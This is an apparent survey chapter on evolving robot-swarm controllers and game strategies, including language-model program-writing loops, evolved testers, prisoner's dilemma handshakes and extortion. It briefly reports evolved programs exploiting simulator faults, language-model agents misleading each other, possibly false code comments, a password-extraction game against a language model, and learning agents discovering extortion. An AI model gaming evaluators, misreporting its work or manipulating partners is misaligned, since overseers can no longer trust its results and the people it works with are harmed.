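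Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, ran a harder test with 24 one-sensor robots of two types, each type with its own controller. They compared novelty search with 5,000 random samples, an obvious control that the first swarm study lacked. They tried three sets of descriptors: the hand-chosen ones, the learned ones, and the output of ResNet18, a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. In each case a program clustered 5,000 results and returned 20 representatives, and a person counted the distinct behaviours among them. These are the averages over the different clustering methods and two versions of each descriptor set:

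| Descriptors | Novelty search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Learned from swarms | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| ResNet18 | 4.8 | 7.7 |

ResNet18 worked well when it was used only to sort random samples. When the search was set to maximise differences as measured by ResNet18, it found swarms whose trails differed by that measure but looked incoherent to a person. These swarms made up between 61% and 72% of the representatives, compared with 27% under random sampling. Descriptors that are good enough for sorting behaviours can therefore still be bad targets for a search.

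The researchers then replaced the clustering with a person. After each of 50 generations, the program showed the three most novel swarms, and the person saved any that looked interesting and new. The person found 16.7 behaviours on average, 91% more than the best automatic method, but saw 150 swarms, while the clustering program returned only 20. A person who looked at 150 random swarms, which is a fairer comparison, found about 12 behaviours. So novelty search added between four and five behaviours, and much of the rest of the advantage over the automatic method came from looking at more candidates.

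The researchers did the judging themselves, and they acknowledge that what counts as a distinct behaviour is subjective. They counted 23 behaviours across all the experiments and knew of no earlier report of 18 of them in robots this simple. This is a weaker claim than if outside experts had judged the behaviours to be new.

Some of the 23 behaviours look like contests. In one, called Snake, a line of robots of one type chases robots of the other type, which back away when they detect it. In another, robots of one type spread outwards while the other type tries to fence them in. The search didn't score catching or escaping, and a robot's sensor couldn't distinguish the two types. The fencing-in behaviour appeared with every set of descriptors and also under random sampling, so finding it didn't require novelty search.

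### From the simulator to the floor

*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) removed the human labels and added real robots. A network learned descriptors from 6,000 videos of randomly chosen controllers. The training program made two altered copies of each video by cropping, rotating and sometimes mirroring it. It then adjusted the network to give the two copies similar descriptors and other videos different ones.

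This method still relies on human choices about what counts as different. For example, mirroring turns a clockwise circle into an anticlockwise one, so the training discourages the network from distinguishing the two. Angular momentum, one of the hand-chosen descriptors, distinguishes them.

In three search runs with each kind of descriptor, the new method found an average of 2.6 distinct behaviours per run, compared with 2.0 for Mattson and Brown's human-trained descriptors and 1.6 for the hand-chosen ones. Searches with the hand-chosen descriptors never found dispersal, although Brown and colleagues had found it with the same five measurements in a larger simulated swarm. With so few runs, these differences are only suggestive.

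Before searching, the researchers measured how their real robots moved, sensed and collided, and adjusted the simulator to match. They then ran 30 of the resulting controllers on eight of the robots, which cost about $80 each, and 27 produced the expected behaviour within three attempts. When they searched in a simulator without most of these adjustments, only 5 of 18 controllers worked.

The unadjusted simulator also produced milling and wall-following, two of the three behaviours that Brown and colleagues had reported as new. Neither worked on the real robots, which got stuck where simulated robots could slide along walls and past each other without friction. Brown and colleagues had modelled a different robot, so their results may not fail in the same way, but they had acknowledged that wall-following depended on frictionless walls. Simulator faults often let robots do things they otherwise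 couldn't, and novelty search rewards those behaviours because they are new.

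## Using language models to write and revise controllers

A search that lengthens the warehouse robot's stop a little at a time never reaches the useful length of 25 seconds, because shorter stops lose time. One way to avoid this problem is to keep a variety of controllers. Another is to have a language model rewrite the program, because the model can replace "never stop" with "park until the aisle is empty" in a single edit.

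Most systems of this kind use a similar loop. This is how it works in FAMOU, a system for evolving game-playing programs that Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Static Evaluation*:

1. The system picks a high-scoring program from its archive.
2. It sends a language model that program's code, the rules of the game and the results against each opponent.
3. The model returns a complete rewritten program.
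4. The system checks that the new program runs and has the required inputs and outputs.
5. The simulator plays it against the opponents, and its score decides whether the search builds on it. Then go back to step 1.

The language model writes and revises controllers but doesn't play in the matches, unlike language-model agents that play directly and sometimes learn to mislead each other. It may explain its changes in comments, but these explanations don't affect selection, and the search drops any change that loses matches.

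### Random edits to program code

Random mutation works well when every edit produces a valid controller, as with Axelrod's strings of Cs and Ds. Random edits to program code are much more likely to break it. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) tried random edits on Python controllers for a pursuit game. When the edits could add, cut or replace any piece of text, none of the resulting programs ran.

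The researchers then wrote their own mutations, such as swapping one number for another, and confined them to the part of the program that chooses the next move. About half of the mutated programs ran, but they hardly differed from the starting program. After 100,000 iterations, the search had filled four cells for pursuers and two for evaders on a map with 625 cells, each for a different kind of program.

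This comparison somewhat favours language models, because the map sorts programs by their text rather than by what they do. Changing one number can turn a losing robot into a winning one while barely changing the text. Still, if none of the programs in a search run, there is nothing to select from.

### Foundation Model Self-Play

In the pursuit game, Car Tag, the pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader can turn freely. If the pursuer catches the evader at step n, out of a maximum of 1,000, the evader scores n/1,000 and the pursuer scores 1 − n/1,000. Each pair plays 100 games from random positions.

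The search starts with a pursuer that heads for the evader's current position and an evader that changes direction at random every 20 steps. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then writes 250 programs for each side. The researchers compared three variants of the method with a control that gets no feedback:

| Version | What the model has to write | What the search keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A better program, given both sides' code and the result | One program per side |
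| Novelty search | A program unlike the examples from the archive | Every program the model judges to be new |
| Quality-diversity | A program unlike the examples from the archive | Every new program, and the better of two similar ones |
| Open loop (control) | Another program, without any match results | One program per side |

The quality-diversity variant resembles MAP-Elites, but nobody has to choose descriptors. The system turns each program's text into a list of 64 numbers and uses it to find the most similar programs in the archive. The language model then judges whether the new program is really different from them. As with the map, a program could count as new because its code is written differently, even if it behaves just like an old one.

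The best pursuers were elaborate. Some simulated many possible futures before each turn, and others ran a small evolutionary search to choose a heading. Good evaders tended to be simple. Some, for example, predicted where the pursuer would go next and moved away from that point. The best quality-diversity programs matched or beat strong handwritten ones in both roles. But each method had only three search runs, and the differences between the champions were not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the two variants that prompted the language model for new programs covered more of the map than the other two.

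The open-loop control received no match results, yet it produced a pursuer that beat some of the strong handwritten ones. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned good control methods from textbooks and public code. They also tried a text game in which players try to extract a password from a language model. The control failed at several levels that all three variants with feedback could beat, so the search seems to have contributed more in this game than in the pursuit task.

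### PolicyEvolve's two pools

The model can learn from a score that a program lost, but not why. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a step in which a language model reads the match logs, lists the program's mistakes and suggests repairs. A second request turns these suggestions into new code. This worked much better than giving the model the raw logs and asking for a new program straight away.

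PolicyEvolve keeps a global pool of the best programs so far and a local pool of drafts for the current round. Each round starts from the three programs in the global pool with the highest Elo ratings, which rise more for beating a stronger opponent. A language model writes a draft, the draft plays against opponents from the global pool, and the model revises it. Once a draft wins about 60% of its matches, PolicyEvolve moves it to the global pool and empties the local one.

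The threshold should stop weak programs from entering the pool, but its value depends on the number of matches. If a draft is exactly as good as its opponents and plays ten matches without draws, it will win at least six of them 38% of the time. The loop keeps revising until a draft passes, so some drafts could get in by luck. (The paper's printed formula for the win rate subtracts losses from wins. That would raise the bar to eight wins in ten, which an equal draft would reach about 5% of the time.)

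The formula for choosing opponents has a similar problem as written. Lv and colleagues want strong opponents to come up more often, so they make the chance of drawing a program proportional to e raised to the power of its rating. A 10-point lead would then make a program about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. Drafts would face almost only the top-rated programs, although the purpose was to test them against a variety of opponents. The code may well rescale the ratings first.

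Lv and colleagues tested the system on a wrestling game in which two balls try to knock each other out of a ring. After 20 rounds, the final program had a 100% win rate against a random player and three programs written by prompting a language model in other ways. Only one of those three prompting methods used match results, and its matches were against a random player. The comparison therefore shows that searching against a pool beats prompting alone, but it did not include reinforcement learning or a program written by a good human programmer.

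In a smaller example, one revision raised the win rate against a random player from 0.47 to 0.55, which the paper calls a clear improvement. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take about 300 matches per program.

### Evolving against every earlier winner

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. Any program can overwrite any cell, including those holding its opponents' code. One type of instruction ends any process that executes it, so a common tactic is to scatter copies where opponents will execute them.

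A battle between N programs has N points to share, spread evenly over up to 80,000 time steps. At each step, the surviving programs split that step's points. If one of two programs kills the other halfway through, it earns half a point before the kill and a full point afterwards, so it wins 1.5 to 0.5.

The search starts from one program and evolves a second to beat it. In each later round, it evolves a new program against all the earlier winners at once, which should reduce cycling. Each round uses MAP-Elites, with the number of processes a program starts and the amount of memory it uses as descriptors. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the changes. It receives the program and a manual for the language but no match results, so the simulator affects the search only through selection.

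Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs:

| Programs tested | Result against the human-written programs |
|---|---|
| One program written by the model without a search | Beat 1.7% on average |
| One evolved program | Beat or tied 27.9% on average |
| All the evolved programs together | At least one beat or tied 96.3% |

The low figure in the top row suggests that the model had learned little about how to win at Core War before the search. The high figure in the bottom row is a combined result for the evolved specialists, counting a human program as matched if any one of them beats or ties with it. A typical specialist did poorly against opponents it hadn't trained on.

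Training against a history of winners produced better all-round players. In 96 runs from different starting programs, the winners beat or tied a larger share of human-written programs, on average, as the rounds went on. Using the full history instead of only the latest winner also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors triples among the winners (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) by 77%. One program that the researchers chose as an example beat 80% of the human-written programs.

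The independent runs also converged in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues describe a program's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written programs. These profiles became more alike across runs over the rounds, although the code stayed as varied as before. The researchers compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes separately. The effect was weak and showed up only when they pooled many runs.

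Some of the convergence may reflect the programs getting better. If every run produced a program that quickly beat all 317 opponents, the profiles would be nearly identical even if the programs won in different ways. Recording what the programs do, such as how often they copy themselves, would test more directly whether their strategies converged. The runs also used the same language model, whose tendencies may have made the programs similar, but that alone wouldn't explain why the profiles grew more alike over time.

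Language models can also find simulator faults. Kumar and colleagues had to add protections to the Core War simulator because some programs exploited unusual cases, for example by making numbers grow extremely large.

### FAMOU and capture the flag

Li and colleagues developed their version of FAMOU for a 2026 competition in which teams of three play capture the flag on a 160-by-80-metre field. A team gets 0.1 points for grabbing the enemy flag and 1 point for carrying it back to a corner on its own side. Defenders can send intruders back to their base by tagging them from within 10 metres.

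The researchers had first trained controllers by reinforcement learning, but these failed to beat handwritten ones. They therefore decided to evolve the handwritten code, in programs of 500 to 1,700 lines. To choose which program to rewrite next, FAMOU adds a bonus to each program's average score:

average score + c × √(2 ln N / n)

N is the number of choices so far, n is the number of times the search has chosen this program, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 0.1 and N is 100. A program that averages 0.50 and has been chosen 50 times scores 0.54, while one that averages 0.45 and has been chosen twice scores 0.66. The search picks the second program because it may have unexplored potential.

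FAMOU changes the way such systems normally score programs. It adds each new champion to the opponent pool with a high weight, so later programs have to beat that champion as well as the original opponents.

FAMOU also doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion finds hardest and shrinks the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With five opponents at 0.20 each, the hardest goes up to 0.40 and the rest go down to 0.15. In this made-up example, the change reverses the ranking of two programs:

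| Program | Win rate against the four easier opponents | Win rate against the hardest | Fitness with equal weights | Fitness after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| B | 75% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The printed rule needs a limit, though. If the same opponent stays hardest and no new one joins the pool, that opponent's weight goes from 0.40 to 0.80 and then to 1.60. The other weights turn negative, so the search would start rewarding programs for losing to those other opponents.

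The remaining change reduces the effect of luck. Games are slow to simulate, so FAMOU first has each program play only three games against each opponent. If eight programs are each evenly matched with an opponent, you would expect one of them to win all three games by chance. In preliminary experiments, the rank correlation between three-game scores and scores from 20 to 40 games was only 0.11, where 1 means that both sets of scores put the programs in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. FAMOU therefore has the most promising programs play 20 games per opponent before it confirms a champion.

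The reported p-value of 0.69 implies that the correlation came from only about 15 programs, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.6. Even so, choosing a champion based on three games would be risky.

### How well the evolved players did

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two similar systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, using two language models and three runs per combination. Each run lasted 400 iterations. The final programs played 20 games against each of five opponents from the search and five held-out opponents. These are the average win rates:

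| System | Language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |

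(Three of the seen rates follow from the overall and unseen averages that the paper reports.)

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against familiar opponents but far worse against new ones, so anyone who tested only against familiar opponents would have picked the wrong system. The gap probably wasn't just because the new opponents were harder. The paper's rough strength ratings average about 79% for the new opponents and about 93% for the four handwritten opponents used in the search, although the two strongest new opponents rate above some of those four. FAMOU also overfits. With Gemini, its win rate fell more against new opponents than either rival system's did, although it was still the highest.

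The systems ran for the same number of iterations, but FAMOU used more computation because it played many extra games to confirm its champions and find their weaknesses. Some of its advantage may come from those games. A fairer test would give the other systems the same total number of games, with the extra ones used for longer searches or more reliable scores.

It's also hard to tell which of the three changes helped. The researchers tested this with Gemini, weighting the score 70% on win rate and 30% on winning margin. The complete system scored 0.521. It scored 0.385 without the longer evaluations, 0.424 without the extra weight on the hardest opponent, and 0.450 without champions in the pool. But it scored 0.432 with all three removed, better than with either of the first two removed alone.

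Each of these reduced versions ran only once. The three full runs with Gemini had a standard deviation of 0.108, and only removing the longer evaluations lowered the score by more than that. So the longer evaluations probably matter most, which fits with how noisy scores from three games are. The rest of the ordering could easily change in a repeat experiment.

The team reports that the strategy also worked outside the simulator, placing first in the competition's hardware round-robin and third in simulation. The hardware result is good evidence that the strategy didn't depend on a simulator fault. We can't tell whether FAMOU's new scoring methods were responsible for its success, because no version without them entered.

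### Recall or invention

Li and colleagues list six tactical mechanisms that the starting programs lacked and the language models added during the search. One looks ahead by simulating 23 possible headings for 1.5 seconds each. Another locks an agent into its role when it is deep in enemy territory, so that it doesn't turn back halfway through an attack. Li and colleagues present these as evidence that language models can produce real innovations.

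A language model's training data includes much of the published literature, so a tactic that is new to the search may have come from that literature. The researchers say that the lookahead method adapts the Dynamic Window Approach, which roboticists published in 1997. Ideas can also come from the prompt. FAMOU's instructions suggest having one agent draw defenders away while another grabs the flag, so a decoy tactic would not have been a discovery.

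Even a claim that a tactic was absent from the starting programs can be hard to check. The paper describes four handwritten starting programs, which already include role assignment and a form of lookahead search. But according to an appendix, all the experiments started from a single, much simpler program, and the appendix lists changing roles during the game as an innovation. Changing roles would be new compared with the simple program but fairly ordinary given the other four.

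A language model's recall of known strategies is useful to someone who only wants to win. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the best responses in PSRO, and describes the model's knowledge of human-like strategies as an advantage. But a researcher who claims a discovery needs evidence that the tactic wasn't already in the model. Several tests could help provide it.

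The simplest test is an open-loop control, in which the model gets as many attempts as the search had but sees no match results. If the tactic still appears, the search wasn't needed to find it. If it doesn't, the case for invention is stronger but still incomplete, because the match results may have led the model to reproduce a tactic from its training data that it would not have produced otherwise.

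Saving every version of the program also helps, because a tactic that arrives complete in one rewrite is more likely to be a known technique than one that develops over many rewrites in response to particular defeats. One FAMOU run jumped from 0.377 to 0.617 in a single step, and comparing the code before and after would show whether the model had added a standard algorithm or just fixed a bug. The model's comments aren't enough, since Kumar and colleagues warn that those in their evolved programs may be false.

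A more direct test is to suppress the knowledge and see whether the model can work out the idea again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three models to stop revealing what they knew about a classic algorithm, then gave them programming problems that call for it. For nine of the 20 algorithms tested, no model succeeded without hints. With step-by-step hints, two of the models succeeded at least once on all 20, so they could usually write the code once they had the idea. Just preventing models from writing an algorithm's name lowered the recovery rate by 19–39%.

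These results suggest that the models rely heavily on familiar names and memorised methods. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their training may not remove all knowledge of an algorithm, so some of the successes may still be recall. The three models were also small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so we can't infer much about the largest models from their failures. The same approach could work for controllers. A researcher could block the words "dynamic window" and related terms, rerun the capture-the-flag search and see whether the lookahead method still appears.

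Changing the rules of the game is another option. In Car Tag, for example, the pursuer could gain speed while driving straight and lose it while turning. A tactic that works only under this unusual rule is unlikely to be in any textbook on pursuit, though the model might still produce it by combining known ideas.

Finally, people have to be able to say what the new idea is. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examines rules that FunSearch, an earlier system of this kind, evolved for fitting items into as few bins as possible. In one version, bins hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100. The evolved rule has 11 conditions, but it amounts to either filling a bin almost completely or leaving more than 21 units free. This makes sense because a gap of 15 units, for example, is too small for any future item.

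That rule used about 2% fewer bins than a standard method, but Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers that did even better. They also found no earlier research on these versions of the problem. Specialists had apparently never tried to beat the standard methods on them, so doing so was weaker evidence of a discovery than it had seemed.

Herrmann and Pallez argue that an interesting idea should explain why a method works and make sense without the generated code. To apply this to a controller, a researcher could write the suspected tactic by hand as a short rule and check whether it still wins. People who know the game and its literature would struggle to judge 1,700 lines of evolved code, but they could probably say whether they had seen the short rule before.

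## Strategies that exploit particular opponents or recognise partners

A strategy can be worth finding even if it isn't new and works against only one system, because someone testing that system wants to know what makes it fail.

### Evolving testers for a rescue team

Kidney and Denzinger's *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (2006) describes a search of this kind for multi-agent systems (MAS). The search tested a team of rescue robots that students had programmed for a university course. The robots work in ARES 2, a simulation of a city after an earthquake, where they dig survivors out of rubble. Some rubble moves only if two, three or four robots dig at once, and robots from rival teams can dig together.

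Strategies that exploit a particular opponent make grading difficult. If the instructor always used the same rival team, students could tune their robots to that rival instead of preparing them for unfamiliar robots.

Kidney and Denzinger left the students' robots unchanged and evolved the strangers. Each candidate in the search was a team of tester robots, and each tester followed a fixed action sequence. The general method goes like this:

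1. State the unwanted behaviour as a condition that a program can check.
2. Write a measure of how far the simulation is from meeting that condition, and calculate it after every round.
3. Run each candidate. If the condition first holds in round j, the candidate's fitness is j. If it never holds, the fitness is the sum of the distances from all the rounds. Lower numbers are better.
4. Breed the better candidates and repeat.

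Summing the distances favours testers that get close early and stay close, even if they never succeed. The builder has to make the distances large enough that a failed run can't have a lower total than a successful one.

Ordinary mutation picks a random round and changes what every tester does in it. Kidney and Denzinger also used targeted mutation, which finds the first round where the distance jumped and changes the testers' actions just before it. Suppose the testers are meant to stop the students' robots from scoring, but those robots rescue a survivor in round 20. Targeted mutation changes what the testers do in round 19, when one of them may have been helping to dig. In a simulation of 50 rounds, ordinary mutation would pick round 19 only one time in 50. Targeted crossover uses the same information to decide where to cut the sequences.

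The researchers wanted to know the best and worst that the students' team of rescue robots could do, so they ran two searches in each world, which had two student robots and two testers. One search evolved testers to hinder the team and used the team's score as the distance. The other evolved testers to help it, and its measure favoured testers that stayed close to the students' robots and a high score for the team. A simulation took about 200 seconds, so the researchers used only seven candidates and ten generations, and each search still took around five hours.

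These are the numbers of survivors for whom the student team got points. The researchers designed the first three worlds by hand and generated the others at random:

| World | Team alone | Better of two copies of the team | With evolved helpers | With evolved hinderers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Special 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Special 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
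| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

The helpers added only one or two survivors to the better of the two ordinary scores, and none in Special 2. But sometimes there was little room for improvement. Special 3 had nine survivors, one of whom needed three diggers, so two robots could rescue at most eight on their own. The student team rescued eight without helpers and all nine with them.

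In Special 3, the hinderers held the team to one survivor, although two survivors were lying in the open and needed no digging. A rival could cause a low score without exposing a fault, just by reaching those survivors first, so the researchers looked at what the robots did. In Special 1 and Special 3, whenever a tester came near, the students' robots stopped trying to dig out survivors they could have rescued alone. Eventually they stopped doing anything, even though they had time and energy left. In the other worlds, they detected that the testers weren't cooperating and carried on alone.

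The testers were much simpler than the robots they defeated, because a rescue robot has to cope with any world and any partner, while a tester only has to cause one failure in one world. For the same reason, the results show that the failure can happen but not how often it would happen with another class's robots. It's also unclear how much evolution contributed, since each search tried only about 70 candidates and Kidney and Denzinger report no comparison with 70 random teams of testers.

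### Defecting first to see what happens

The rescue testers already knew which team they were facing, but Axelrod's evolved controllers had to identify each opponent during the match, because each one used the same 70-letter string against eight different opponents.

In most of Axelrod's runs, the evolved rules made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95% of the time and cooperated almost fully with seven of the eight opponents. But in the 11 runs that did substantially better, the controllers tested each opponent by defecting in the first round, and sometimes in the second, then chose their next moves according to how it reacted. Against one of the eight they kept defecting profitably. With most of the others they returned to cooperation, which Axelrod calls apologising, though they lost some cooperation with two of them.

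He counted a population as substantially better if its median controller scored at least 450 points, about 5% more than tit-for-tat's 428. None of the programs that people had submitted to the tournament had scored that high.

An opening defection is useless, and usually harmful, unless the controller can already make use of the reply. In a population that has settled on something like tit-for-tat, selection will therefore tend to remove the mutation before the rest of the strategy can evolve, which is probably why the strategy never appeared in most runs. Crossover seems to have helped, since 11 of 40 runs with two parents per offspring reached the higher scores, compared with only 5 of 40 with one parent.

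Axelrod doubted that these rules would do well elsewhere. They depend on one exploitable opponent, which always made up the same share of the pool in his experiment. If successful strategies multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out, that opponent would become rarer and the rules' advantage would shrink.

Coevolution tests exploitative strategies, because their victims can adapt. In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, 20 machines with random transitions played against each other and evolved together. In the run reported in detail, the first successful machines mixed cooperation with occasional defection. Across repeated runs, however, cooperation won out whenever only the highest scorers survived each generation. It took the form of trigger strategies, which cooperate until the other player defects and then punish it, so a player gains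 nothing by testing them with a defection.

When errors are possible, a player cannot tell an opponent's deliberate test from an accidental defection. Miller found that imperfect reporting of moves changed which finite state machines evolved. *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors* reports a similar effect, with the evolved machines becoming simpler, returning cooperation less and tolerating fewer defections as errors became more likely.

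### Training against more than 170 opponents

Evolved controllers can also do well by being cautious. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper and colleagues trained lookup tables, finite state machines and neural networks against more than 170 opponents, including many from the research literature. They usually ran 500 generations with a population of 40 and a mutation rate of 10%, keeping the best ten controllers each generation.

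The researchers then held a tournament of 176 strategies, with matches of 200 rounds, and repeated it 50,000 times. The top 11 by median score were all trained controllers. The table shows two of them with the best human-designed strategy and two strategies that won far more matches:

| Strategy | Points per round | Matches won out of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved lookup table | 2.955 | 48 |
| Evolved 16-state machine | 2.952 | 57 |
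| DBS, the best human design | 2.857 | 32 |
| ZD-Extort-4, an extortion strategy | Outside the top 15 | 151 |
| Constant defection | Outside the top 15 | 162 |

A player that always defects never scores less than its opponent, but 200 rounds of mutual defection earn each player only 200 points, compared with 600 for mutual cooperation. The trained controllers won at most about a third of their matches but still had the highest total scores.

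The evolved lookup table chooses its move from the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, which gives 64 possible situations. Tables that used the opponent's opening moves generally did better than those that didn't. After 100 rounds, two opponents may have made the same recent moves for different reasons, and their opening moves help to tell them apart.

Unlike Axelrod's 11 populations, these controllers never defect first, but they retaliate quickly when an opponent defects. This is probably because the opponent pool included several strategies that respond to one or two defections by defecting for the rest of the match. Defecting first to test those opponents would lose far more points than it gained.

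Most of the tournament's entrants had also been training opponents, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the controllers would do against unfamiliar strategies. Some entrants were new to most of the controllers, because Harper and colleagues had trained those controllers before DBS and several other strategies were added to the collection. Random errors had a clearer effect, with the 16-state machine falling from third place to tenth when the program flipped 5% of moves. Another 16-state machine, which had trained with such errors, came third, behind DBS and a neural network that had also trained with them.

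### Machines that recognise their copies

Many of the same researchers then changed the score. In Knight, Harper and colleagues' *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), a controller did well if copies of it took over a population. The population follows a Moran process:

1. Every member plays a match against every other member.
2. The program picks one member to copy, with chances proportional to the points it earned.
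3. The copy replaces a member picked at random.
4. The steps repeat until only one kind of controller is left.

During training, half of the population were copies of the candidate, and the other half were copies of one of 150 opponents. The score was the candidate's average chance of taking over. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced three finite state machines:

| Machine | States | Population size | Random errors | Opening against a copy of itself |
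|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | 16 | 12 | None | Cooperate, cooperate, defect |
| TF2 | 16 | 10 | None | Cooperate, defect, defect |
| TF3 | 8 | 8 | 1% of moves | No special opening |

When TF1 meets a copy of itself, both cooperate twice, both defect in the third round, and both cooperate from then on. Knight and colleagues call such an opening a handshake. If an opponent doesn't defect in the third round, TF1 almost never cooperates with it again. The machines have no labels that identify them to each other, and nobody wrote a recognition rule. The researchers already knew of handshakes from human-designed strategies such as Collective Strategy, which opens by cooperating once and then defecting.

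The benefit is easiest to see with a simplified handshaker that opens like TF1, cooperates with anyone who does the same and always defects against everyone else. Put one newcomer among 11 residents and let each pair play 200 rounds:

| Newcomer | Residents | Newcomer's total | Each resident's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | Tit-for-tat | 6,600 | 6,600 |
| Constant cooperator | Handshakers | 66 | 6,976 |
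| Handshaker | Tit-for-tat | 2,288 | 6,203 |

Tit-for-tat players can't distinguish a constant cooperator from another tit-for-tat player, because neither ever defects first. A constant cooperator that enters a tit-for-tat population therefore earns as much as everybody else and has a 1 in 12 chance of taking over by luck. Handshakers recognise it as a stranger in round three and exploit it for the remaining 197 rounds. Two handshakers each lose only 2 points per match by recognising each other.

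The last row shows the drawback. A lone handshaker has no copies to cooperate with, and its defection ruins its relationship with the residents.

Knight and colleagues found this pattern when they tested all pairs of 164 strategies. These are the results for populations of 14, averaged over the opponents:

| Strategy | Rank as a lone newcomer | Chance of surviving a lone newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | 23rd | 99.8% |
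| TF1 | 46th | 99.7% |
| TF2 | 30th | 99.5% |
| TF3 | 16th | 95.9% |
| 16-state machine trained for points | 1st | Less than 95.8% |

If two strategies were equally successful, a single newcomer would take over 7.1% of the time and the residents would survive the other 92.9%. The machine trained to score points took over from a single copy in 21% of cases, about three times the expected rate, but it wasn't among the 16 strategies best at keeping others out.

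Machines trained for points don't appear to have handshakes, so Knight and colleagues reasonably conclude that the score caused them. They also evolved some other controllers with handshakes, including a lookup table that defects first and then cooperates. But TF3 was trained for the same goal and has no handshake. Its training differed in the number of states, the population size and the presence of errors, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

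Errors are a good candidate explanation. With 1% of moves flipped, about 6% of three-round openings between two copies would contain at least one wrong move, and each copy could then play the rest of the match as if its opponent were a different machine. Training 16-state machines several times with errors and several times without would help to settle whether errors are the cause.

A handshake identifies partners by their behaviour rather than their ancestry, so TF2 also cooperates with Fortress3 and Fortress4, two other strategies in the collection that use a similar handshake. A controller could copy the opening, gain the benefits of cooperation and defect later. TF1 limits the damage by defecting in response.

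### How extortion works

A controller can exploit a wide range of opponents without identifying them. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that, in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the last round can fix a relationship between the two players' scores, whatever strategy the opponent uses and however much it remembers. These are called zero-determinant strategies, and the ones that fix an unequal share of the gains are called extortion strategies.

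Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual defection earns each player 1 point per round, so call anything above 1 a player's surplus. Suppose the extortioner wants three times the opponent's surplus. It can get this by choosing its moves with the following chances:

| Extortioner's and opponent's last moves | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in cooperation | Extortioner's surplus − 3 × opponent's surplus |
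|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, which counts as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. For example, if it has just cooperated and its chance of cooperating again is 11/13, the change is −2/13, or −4/26.

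Over a long match, these changes must average zero because the extortioner's rate of cooperation has to stay between 0 and 1. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so the last column must also average zero. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times the opponent's. The opponent's moves affect how often each row occurs, but they can't change this ratio.

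Against a constant cooperator, only the first and third rows occur. The extortioner ends up cooperating in 7 of every 11 rounds and defecting in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 points per round. The cooperator averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11.

The opponent can hold the extortioner's surplus at zero by always defecting, but then it gets no surplus either. It scores highest against this extortioner by always cooperating. An opponent that maximises only its own score will therefore always cooperate, even though the extortioner's surplus is three times as large.

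### A learning agent rediscovers it

An opponent that learns by trial and error to increase its own score is therefore easy to exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe M-FOS, a 2022 method for training an agent to influence how its opponents learn, without giving the agent an explicit model of those opponents. Agents trained this way learned to extort their opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which surprised the researchers.

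Press and Dyson had already discovered extortion, so the strategy wasn't new to experts, but the M-FOS agents had no prior knowledge of it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the human discovery came at most a decade earlier and that, with slightly different timing, a machine could have discovered extortion first.

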